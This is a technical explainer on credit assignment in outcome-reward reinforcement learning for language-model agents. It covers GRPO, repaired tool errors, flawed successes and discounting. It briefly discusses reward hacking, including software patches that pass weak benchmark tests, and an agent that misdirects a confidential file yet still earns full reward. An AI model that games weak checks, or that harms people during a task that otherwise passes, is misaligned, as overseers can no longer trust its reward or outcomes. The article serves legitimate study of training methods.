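# Credit assignment failures in outcome-reward reinforcement learning for AI agents

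## How agents are trained on final outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now apply it to language-model agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a web browser. Very often the only reward comes at the end of the task and depends on whether the result is right.

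Suppose an agent that can run Python is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 share no factor with 84 except 1. The agent reasons for a few lines and writes a program that tests each number with the function `gcd`, but it forgets to import the function, and Python returns an error. The agent adds the missing line and runs the program again, which prints 286. It submits 286 as its answer, and a checker compares this with the stored solution and gives a reward of 1.

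That is one run, or one complete attempt at a task, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout. Each of its three turns consists of one model output, here some reasoning plus a program or an answer, and whatever the environment sends back. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output given the text so far. The 1 at the end is an outcome reward, a single reward for success or failure, with no separate rewards for individual turns.

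### Why developers reward the outcome

The Chinese company DeepSeek did most to popularise this kind of training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded according to fixed rules. A program compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran its code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning inside designated tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. During training, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher guessed that nearly all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models had drawn on R1 somehow.

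Rewards like these cost almost nothing per run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that labelling every step is expensive. Its reference case is a mathematics study by Lightman and colleagues, in which feedback on each reasoning step produced a significantly better reward model than feedback on final answers alone, but required 800,000 human labels.

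DeepSeek also wanted to avoid reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It had found that learned reward models, whether they score whole answers or single steps, were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, so it avoided them for reasoning tasks. Exact checks make reward hacking harder but not impossible. Chen and colleagues cite a manual inspection of software patches that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, which found that about 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak to verify the fix.

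### From a reward to an update

The training step rests on the policy gradient. For each action in a run, the algorithm works out which change to the model's parameters would make that action more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction if the action was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad, by an amount that depends on how good or bad. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the usual form:

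$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J$ for the expected reward. The situation $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. In most implementations an action is a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. Credit assignment is the problem of choosing a good value for $A_t$, the number that determines whether the update makes that token more or less likely, and how strongly.

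Training does not reinforce or discourage text that the model did not write. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's replies. Only the probabilities of the choices depend on $\theta$, so the replies drop out of the gradient. For example, the model reads Python's error messages, but training does not make it more or less likely to write them. Developers enforce this with a mask that excludes such text from the loss. The search agents in *CriticSearch* (2025), for instance, learn from their own reasoning, queries and answers, while the search engine's results are masked.

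The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the final reward of the run. This gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate is very noisy, especially when most rewards are 0 or 1. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the situation but not on the action taken in it. Lambert shows that this reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

A natural baseline is the value of the situation, which is the final reward expected if the current policy continues from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy solves the `gcd` problem in a quarter of its runs, so the value at the start is 0.25. Suppose also that after an error message this policy tends to abandon the code and guess, so the value there is only 0.2. Once the corrected program has printed 286, the model only has to copy the number, so the value is perhaps 0.95.

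The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. It is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the situation and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward after taking action $a$ in it. The turn that repairs the program has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. A single run isn't enough to determine these numbers, so every algorithm has to estimate them, and in training "advantage" usually means the estimate.

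One way to get an estimate is to train a critic, a second model that predicts value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences, uses this approach. Its critic predicts value at every token, so different parts of a run can receive different advantages. However, the critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well when the only reward comes at the last token.

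### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic because of those two drawbacks. It instead scores each run against other runs on the same task. With a binary outcome reward, it works as follows.

1. The current policy attempts one task $G$ times. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.
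2. A checker gives each run $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
5. Every token that the model wrote in run $i$ receives the resulting number as its advantage.

As a formula, for every model-written token $t$ in run $i$:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

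Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the `gcd` problem and two succeed, including the run described above. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the run described above, the faulty program that caused the error gets the same +1.73 as the corrected program and the final answer.

This is called a shared advantage because every token in the run gets the same number. The group mean is in effect an estimate of the value at the start of the task, and GRPO uses it as the baseline for every later token too. A good critic's value estimate would have risen from 0.2 to 0.95 when the repair worked. GRPO doesn't estimate value partway through a run, so nothing it computes reflects that rise.

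Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer in the group. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success receives $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure receives $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A lone success among eight runs gets +2.65 and a lone failure gets −2.65, compared with +1 and −1 in an evenly split group. Lambert describes this as a bias towards tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Some developers omit the division, which removes the bias but also weakens the signal from hard tasks on which only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the tasks most worth learning from.

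When all eight runs succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Under a binary reward, GRPO therefore learns about the task only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the only gradient left in the other groups comes from the KL term, an optional penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Its training method discards those groups and collects runs until it has a full batch with nonzero advantages.

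GRPO also uses PPO's clipping. Once training on a batch has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion in the direction of its advantage, that token stops contributing to the update. This limits the size of the change but doesn't correct an advantage that credits or blames the wrong token.

Several later algorithms adjust the baseline or the clipping. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out compares each run with the average of the others, and Group Sequence Policy Optimization clips whole responses instead of single tokens. According to Lambert, both still use one advantage for the whole response, so the consequences of a shared advantage are not limited to GRPO.

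### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the final outcome. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program that plays a game learns at the end whether it has won, but the result does not show which of its many decisions deserve the credit. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis dealt with the version in which the decisions are spread out over time. The classical remedy that grew out of such work is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of value using the next prediction, without waiting for the end. PPO's critic belongs to this tradition. Algorithms that drop the critic save a great deal of memory but lose this remedy.

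How much that matters depends on the run. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, compares typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
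| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

R1-Zero's training belongs in the upper part of this table because each run is one long chain of reasoning that ends in one answer. Agents mostly belong further down, with runs of roughly 10 to 100 or more turns. The number of turns distinguishes the two kinds of task better than the number of tokens, since a solution to a competition problem can be longer than an entire shopping run. After each turn, the environment adds something that the model did not write and often could not predict, such as a failed request or a changed web page, and much of the environment's state stays hidden. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference by treating ordinary language model training as a single-step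 decision problem and an agent's task as a long sequence of decisions in an environment it sees only in part.

The actions in an agent's run are also more varied. Choosing the right tool may decide the task, and formatting the output may hardly matter, but a shared advantage credits both equally. Grading the actions separately isn't easy either. A reader can often check a line of algebra on its own, but how useful a search query is depends on what the search returns.

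Longer runs tend to make a single final reward less informative about each step, a pattern Chen and colleagues also find across the literature on long tasks, but the size of the effect has to be measured case by case. Zhang at one point estimates that with 100 turns and a binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. Later in the same survey, Zhang makes the safer claim that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline, the mix of runs, and how the contributions of different actions vary together.

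### The benchmarks

Experiments on this problem repeatedly use seven benchmarks. The agent produces an answer or a program in the first three and interacts with an environment in the other four.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
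- LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests and runs the model's code against tests.
- ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a household, where the agent types commands to carry out chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it away.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- Search-QA stands for question answering with a search engine, where the agent looks up facts, often in several steps, before it answers.
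- AppWorld simulates everyday apps for things like messages, shopping and payments, which the agent operates by writing code.

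## How a mistake is rewarded when the task succeeds

The run on the `gcd` problem succeeded even though its first program crashed. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) calls such a run a noisy success, meaning that the agent reaches the right result after one or more erroneous actions. Tool use produces many noisy successes because the agent can try again after an interpreter returns an error message.

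Suppose the policy makes eight new attempts at the problem later in training, and five succeed. Two of the five successes and one of the three failures began with a program that lacked the import. GRPO then gives every token the model wrote an advantage of about +0.77 if the run succeeded and about −1.29 if it failed.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that these numbers depend only on how many runs in the group succeeded and failed, not on what the agent did during a run. In both noisy successes, the crashed program and its repair each get +0.77.

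Xu and colleagues object that two actions with conflicting roles receive identical reinforcement. The actions do receive equal credit, but the two updates don't cancel, because they apply in different situations. One makes the model more likely to omit the import when it has seen only the problem. The other makes it more likely to write a corrected program when an error message is already in the text. A policy can learn both habits together, leaving out the import and then adding it once Python returns the error.

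The probabilities of all possible first programs add up to 1, so the faulty program competes with the correct one for probability. In this group, the faulty opening appeared in two successes and one failure, for a total of 2 × 0.77 − 1.29 = +0.26. The correct opening appeared in three successes and two failures, for a total of 3 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29 = −0.26. Training on this group therefore makes the mistake more likely.

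### Whether the errors average out

Training uses thousands of groups, and a misleading one matters little if the others outweigh it. A simplified task with invented numbers shows when they do. The agent's first tool call is wrong 40% of the time. After a correct call, the agent succeeds with probability 0.6. After an error, it repairs the mistake with probability 0.8. A repair fully undoes the error, so the agent then succeeds with the same probability of 0.6. Without a repair, it always fails.

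The value after an error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The value before the first call is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.552. The error's true advantage is 0.48 − 0.552 = −0.072, and a correct call's true advantage is +0.048. An ideal update would make the error slightly less likely. But 48% of the runs that contain the error succeed, and the error gets a positive advantage in all of them.

The plain policy gradient, which gives each token the run's reward minus the baseline, still has the right sign on average. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show why by splitting a run's result into the changes in the chance of success along the way. For a noisy success in this example, the changes are:

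| Point in the run | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 0.552 | |
| After the faulty call | 0.480 | −0.072 |
| After the repair | 0.600 | +0.120 |
| After the task succeeds | 1.000 | +0.400 |

The changes add up to +0.448, which is the reward of 1 minus the baseline of 0.552. The faulty call is credited with the whole sum, although its own effect is only −0.072. After the error, the later changes average out to zero. The agent gains 0.12 if it repairs the call, which has probability 0.8, and loses 0.48 if it doesn't, which has probability 0.2. After a repair, it gains 0.4 with probability 0.6 and loses 0.6 with probability 0.4. Over enough runs, the faulty call's average credit therefore approaches −0.072. Pang and Wang's proof assumes an environment without randomness, but random replies from a tool would only add more terms that average out.

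The number of samples needed can be large, though. In a run with the error, the reward is 1 with probability 0.48 and 0 otherwise, so a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The mean over $n$ samples has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.072 at about 48 samples. A group of eight contains 3.2 such errors on average, so 48 samples take about 15 groups. Even then, the mean has about a one-in-six chance of having the wrong sign. It takes about 190 samples for 0.072 to equal two standard errors.

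Runs with a correct first call also provide evidence about the choice, and counting them reduces the number of runs needed for one standard error from about 120 to about 70. In practice, though, mistakes take many forms. A missing import on one problem and a misspelt variable on another are different tokens in different contexts, so they count as samples of one error only to the extent that the model generalises from one to the other.

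### Noise and indifference

The signal depends heavily on how well the agent repairs its mistakes. If $e$ is the error rate, $\rho$ the probability of a repair and $s$ the probability of success after a correct or repaired call, the error's advantage is

$$A_{\text{error}} = -(1-e)(1-\rho)\,s$$

With $e = 0.4$ and $s = 0.6$, different repair rates give:

| Repair rate | Value after the error | Value before the call | Error's advantage | Samples for one standard error |
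|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.552 | −0.072 | about 48 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.588 | −0.018 | about 750 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | no number is enough |

Halving the chance that a repair fails halves the advantage and roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Training tends to lower this chance, because successful runs reinforce their repairs as well as their errors. As the agent gets better at fixing a mistake, the pressure to stop making it therefore weakens.

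At repair rates of 0.80 and 0.95, the error lowers the chance of success, but sampling noise from luck later in the run hides the effect. More runs or a better estimate of the advantage would reveal it. A perfect critic would assign −0.072 to a single error by comparing the values before and after it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces GRPO's trouble to two estimation defects: each advantage relies on a single final result, and the baseline is fixed at the start of the task. In the example, GRPO compares a repair with a baseline of 0.552, although the value at that point is 0.48. This baseline adds noise to the estimate but does not change its average direction.

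At a repair rate of 1, the agent always repairs the error. If the repair does no further harm, the error does not change the probability of success, which is the objective. More runs would only estimate this zero effect more precisely, and a perfect critic would return exactly zero. To discourage the error, developers have to change what they reward.

GRPO's objective has the same property. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) prove that, with binary rewards, a simplified GRPO update follows on average the gradient of an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For large groups, this function is close to the arcsine of the square root of this probability. The proof holds for any group size but leaves out clipping and length weighting. On a single task, any policy that always ends with a correct answer is optimal under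 this objective, even if it makes mistakes first.

A theorem that seems to promise more depends on the same condition. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, consider a policy that reasons correctly with probability $p_c$. Correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. With large groups, the expected GRPO advantage of flawed reasoning is

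$$-\frac{p_c(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is negative whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, which Wen and colleagues assume because pretraining has taught the model to connect sound reasoning with right answers. That is plausible for a mathematical argument written in one go. Tool errors strain the assumption, because an error message tells the agent what to fix and can bring $\beta$ very close to $\alpha$. If the two are equal, the expected advantage is zero.

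Although the average pressure on the error rate is zero, individual groups still push it up or down by chance, as the group of eight did, and nothing in this task systematically brings it back. But if the same careless habit causes mistakes that are hard to repair in other training tasks, the policy may learn to avoid it there and carry the improvement over to this one.

A failed call usually has some effect on the expected reward, because it leaves an error message in the agent's history. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through, inserted one invalid action and its error message into the history, and let the agent continue. The state of the household and the number of actions left were unchanged, but the agent's success rate fell by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points.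 Inserting a neutral turn with as many tokens lowered it by only 0.9 to 2.3 points, so between nearly half and most of the loss came from the error itself rather than the longer text.

Suppose the error in the worked example leaves the agent 4.5 percentage points less likely to succeed, even when the agent is certain to repair it. The error's expected advantage is then −0.027 instead of zero, and it takes about 340 samples for the standard error of the mean to shrink to that size. Wang, An and colleagues write that outcome-only training does not account for this reduced chance of success. That claim is too strong. Two successful runs do get the same reward, but errors that lead to more failures still lower the average reward of the runs that contain them. The training objective therefore includes the effect, but noise makes it hard to detect.

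### Where GRPO departs from the plain gradient

When rewards are binary, GRPO's division by the standard deviation has little effect on this problem. Pang and Wang show that with large groups, GRPO's expected update is the plain policy gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on the task. This doubles every advantage in the worked example, so the error's −0.072 becomes −0.145. On a task that the policy solves 95% of the time, the multiplier is about 4.6. The division shifts weight between tasks, but the multiplier is always positive, so it can't make training encourage an error that would otherwise be discouraged on average. The division also scales noise and signal equally, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed on a given task.

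That reassurance does not apply to every kind of reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced well-calibrated predictions.

The original GRPO formula also weights runs by length, dividing each run's contribution by its number of tokens. A failed run with an advantage of −1.29 puts a weight of about −0.0065 on each token if it has 200 tokens, but only −0.0016 if it has 800. An error that leads into a long loop of failed retries therefore gets a weaker penalty than one that ends the run quickly. Some implementations avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in a batch, as *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does.

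Clipping offers little protection against a wrongly rewarded error. As Wang, Basu and colleagues point out, the probabilities have not yet changed at the first update on a batch, so the full advantage applies. Later updates on the same batch may reach the limit on how far a token's probability can move. Clipping then caps how much that batch can reinforce either the faulty program or the repair.

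### Discounts, length penalties and limits

Developers can penalize an error that the agent later repairs by reducing the reward for longer runs. They usually do this with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which multiplies the final reward once for every turn between an action and the end of the run. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma$ to 1, so they apply no discount. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) connects this to GRPO, which in effect treats a whole multi-turn run as one action, so there are no separate turns to discount and the incentive to finish quickly disappears. Developers can still reduce the reward of longer runs before GRPO compares them.

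Suppose the agent in the worked example always repairs its error, which takes one extra turn, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The value after the error is then 0.57, compared with 0.6 in a run without the error. The error's advantage is −0.018, the same as with a repair rate of 0.95 and no discount. With discounting, the error therefore lowers the objective even though the agent always repairs it.

The noise remains, and a milder discount makes the penalty for an extra turn even smaller relative to it. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents for long research tasks, uses a $\gamma$ of 0.995. Under this discount, the third step of a five-step success gets a reward of about 0.99, and the third step of a 20-step success gets about 0.92. A single extra turn changes the reward far less than those fifteen do. In the worked example, this discount would give the error an advantage of only −0.0018, and about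 73,000 samples would be needed to put the mean one standard error from zero.

When a discount is combined with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, even a tiny discount can strongly discourage repaired errors once the agent nearly always succeeds. Suppose all eight runs in a group succeed, and three of them needed one extra turn to repair an error. Without a discount, every advantage is zero. If the developer multiplies each final reward by 0.995 per turn, the rewards differ by half a percent, and the division magnifies that difference. The five shorter runs get an advantage of about +0.77 and the three longer ones about −1.29. A discount of 0.95 would give the same advantages. But the whole run shares the advantage, so the repair gets −1.29 as well. A run that spent its extra turn checking the answer would get the same penalty.

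Computing a separate discounted return for each turn doesn't isolate the error either. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the crashed program in the three-turn `gcd` run gets about 0.90, the corrected program 0.95 and the answer 1. An excellent first turn in a three-turn success would also get 0.90. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, arguing that discounting does not separate the steps of a run by what they contributed. Schubert (2022) makes the broader point in a master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, that closeness in time is an imperfect proxy for relevance. Training discourages the error only by comparing it with a correct first program in other runs, which would have earned 0.95.

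Discounts shorten runs. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and takes about 5.6 turns by their estimate. With smaller values of $\gamma$, the model took fewer turns and came close to that figure. This game is a favourable case for discounting because unnecessary guesses have no benefit.

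Elsewhere, extra steps can be useful. At a $\gamma$ of 0.95, a turn spent checking the work increases the discounted reward only if it raises a 60% chance of success to more than about 63%. If the improvement is smaller, training discourages the check even though it helps the agent finish the task. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted models gave shorter answers with the same average accuracy as undiscounted ones. However, the comparison used the discount that shortened answers most without reducing training accuracy, so it shows that a suitable discount existed for those models and datasets. The same experiments indicate that too strong a discount favours short attempts even when they succeed less often. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened runs but made agents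 fail hard tasks. At all three model sizes, from 4 to 35 billion parameters, their method worked better without a discount.

A length penalty subtracts an amount for each token or turn, whereas discounting multiplies the reward. Both lower the reward when an agent takes extra steps to repair an error, but they can treat failures differently. A discounted failure is worth 0 however long it took. If a length penalty applies to failures too, a quick failure scores higher than a slow one, so an agent that is likely to fail can score higher by giving up early.

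A limit on turns or tokens penalises a repaired error only when it causes the agent to run out of turns or tokens. The same early error may have no effect on the reward in a short task but turn a success into a failure in a long one. Liu and colleagues note that developers who train with GRPO tune the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour, instead of using a discount.

Pang and Wang's experiments show that a limit on response length can change which behaviour training favours. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce it. The model could work backwards from the output or try candidates by brute force. Cutting the response limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens during training made it work backwards more often on harder test problems. They also tested a limit on moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes,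 by mixing in tasks that counted as solved only if the agent finished within two moves of the shortest solution. Ordinary training deteriorated, and training with the mixture went better. However, the added tasks also used smaller grids, so the limit was not the only change. Neither experiment measured repaired tool errors.

### Other steps the final check does not test

The arithmetic in the worked example applies to any step that the final check does not test directly, not only to a call that crashes. If a search agent repeats a query and still finds the right answer, the repeated query gets the same positive advantage as the useful one. Wang, Basu and colleagues point to such detours as a source of misplaced credit in search agents. If the extra search has no effect on the chance of a correct answer, outcome training does not, on average, make that search more or less likely. If the search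 fills the context with distracting text, it has a small negative advantage that noise may hide.

Outcome rewards also credit lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a random choice is right a quarter of the time. If only one of 16 runs picks the right option, GRPO gives that run an advantage of about +3.87, even though guessing alone would produce four correct runs on average. Whether training encourages guessing over time depends on how often the alternative succeeds. Suppose the policy guesses in half its runs and reasons in the other half, and reasoning succeeds 60% of the time. Guessing then has an average advantage of −0.175 (before dividing by the standard deviation), and about six guesses are enough to put that average one standard error below zero. If the question is so hard that reasoning also succeeds only 25% of the time, training favors neither. Guessing is therefore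 hardest to train away on questions that the model can't yet solve.

The size of this problem depends on the form of the answers. Wang, Basu and colleagues classify about 56% of the problems in a standard mathematics training set as having answers from a limited range, but most of those ranges are wide. Their figures for each answer type imply that guessing uniformly at random within the right range would solve only about 1.5% of the whole set, although a model that has learned which answers are common could do better.

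When an agent acts on the world, a step that the check doesn't test can do harm as well as waste time. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong colleague, notices, and then sends it to the right one. If the check only confirms that the right colleague has the file, the run earns full reward and both messages get the same credit. Even a perfect estimate of each action's effect on that reward would not penalize the first message, because it did not make success less likely. Changing the check to also fail runs with stray messages would help.

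## How often successful runs contain mistakes, and what training does to them

The calculations above predict that an outcome reward does little to discourage mistakes the agent can repair. In real models, three claims need separate evidence: that mistakes remain in successful runs after training, that the reward is responsible, and that the mistakes make the final model worse. Counting mistakes can only establish the first. The other two require a comparison with a model trained differently.

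### Failed tool calls after training

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, made the most direct count. At Microsoft, they trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only the final answer. They then tracked the share of tool calls that failed within correctly answered runs. Under plain GRPO this share fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and about 10% for Qwen3-14B. (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the last number gives the parameters in billions.)

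The share of successful runs with at least one failed call must be higher than the share of calls that fail. If a run makes five calls and each fails independently 10% of the time, 41% of runs contain a failure. Real failures tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers that figure.

The rate also varies greatly between models. The ALFWorld success rates reported by Wang, An and colleagues imply that about 4% of GPT-5.1's successful runs contained a failed action, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.

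They also compared small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward alone:

| Task and model size | Tool-using runs with a failure (%) | Share of text taken up by failures (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with Python, 4B | 40.3 → 41.4 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 47.9 → 50.4 |
| Maths with Python, 8B | 30.0 → 38.4 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 51.3 → 55.1 |
| Charts with image tools, 4B | 7.8 → 7.1 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 42.4 → 44.3 |
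| Charts with image tools, 8B | 1.4 → 12.6 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 48.8 → 49.2 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 83.6 → 84.2 | 18.1 → 23.7 | 17.9 → 17.8 |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 27.0 → 18.3 | 6.7 → 8.7 | 31.4 → 31.2 |

After training, failed calls and their error messages took up more of the text in all six settings, although the share of runs with a failure fell in two of them. Among successful ALFWorld runs, the share with a failure rose from about 48% to 58% for the 4B model and from 7% to 12% for the 8B model. These figures have no error bars, and training did not raise the success rate on ALFWorld, so those two results are weak evidence of what successful training does.

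In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared single actions instead. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a programming task that allowed several attempts and on FrozenLake, a grid-crossing puzzle. They put the trained and untrained models in the same intermediate situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed and each move by its exact value assuming perfect play afterward.

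The trained model chose better actions in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose better actions in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. It also finished more of these tasks, with 38.5% against 22.9% in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

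The worked example predicts this pattern when an agent gets better at repairs. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. A low-scoring step isn't always a mistake, though. An agent with several attempts may do well to submit a rough program early and see how it fails.

Training had nearly the opposite effect in a different kind of task. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that can crop and zoom into an image. Training mainly reduced the errors that the tool caused on questions the models could already answer without it, and did little to help them correct their failures. The difference may arise because a badly chosen crop produces no error message, so the mistake is more likely to lead to a wrong answer, and an outcome reward then discourages it.

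### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A successful run can also contain a wrong step that no tool flags. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which predates GRPO, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each school maths problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. Human raters then checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model.

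The raters found a wrong step in 19.8% of these solutions, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy. The raters often disagreed, so the ranges are wide. The first model's rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough, and the imitation model's was 4.8% and 18.0%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only the imitation model had full human solutions to copy. When the researchers added final-answer training to the imitation model, its rate rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not significant. These results show that solutions selected by final answer can still contain errors, but not that the selection causes them.

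*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in modern reinforcement learning. It defines a flawed success as a correct answer reached through at least one logically invalid step. That step may never be corrected, whereas in the `gcd` run the agent repaired its program before answering.

One of their examples is an AIME problem about a set of whole numbers. The model miscounted the possibilities, failed to reach the required total of 2,024, and settled on the numbers 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The correct set (4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11) also adds up to 55.

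To count such cases, they had Qwen3-32B judge the reasoning in correct solutions from three models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. It marked the reasoning as flawed in 20% to 40% of the solutions. On a benchmark with known labels, about 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught about 91% of the flawed ones. If it was equally accurate here, its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the 20% to 40% estimate would be about right.

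The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward and repeated the count during training. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers that were flawed stayed at about 30%, so the number of flawed successes grew along with the number of sound ones.

A constant share doesn't prove that the reward sustains the flaws. In a separate simulation of the stages of learning, Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed successes made up a large share of the correct answers on problems the model rarely solved, and a much smaller share on problems it usually solved. A model in training keeps starting to solve harder problems, and its first successes on them may often be flawed. That could hold the overall share steady while the model's reasoning on easier problems improves.

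*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found fewer flawed successes on questions about images. In one pass through the training data, they made up 8.9% of all responses, or about 15% of the responses with a right answer. In one, the model correctly answered that a picture showed four horses, but it had missed a real horse and counted one that wasn't there. This count is stricter because two judge models had to reject a response. People who checked 1,000 of the rejected responses confirmed errors in 95.8% of them.

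### Lucky finishes

Judges can misread reasoning. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used a test that doesn't need a judge. They took maths runs from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, kept the first 90% of the reasoning in each run, and had the model finish it again several times. If the reasoning has settled the answer by that point, nearly every new ending should be correct.

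For short, correct runs on hard problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were correct on average, so some of the original successes were partly due to luck. The percentage was higher for longer runs.

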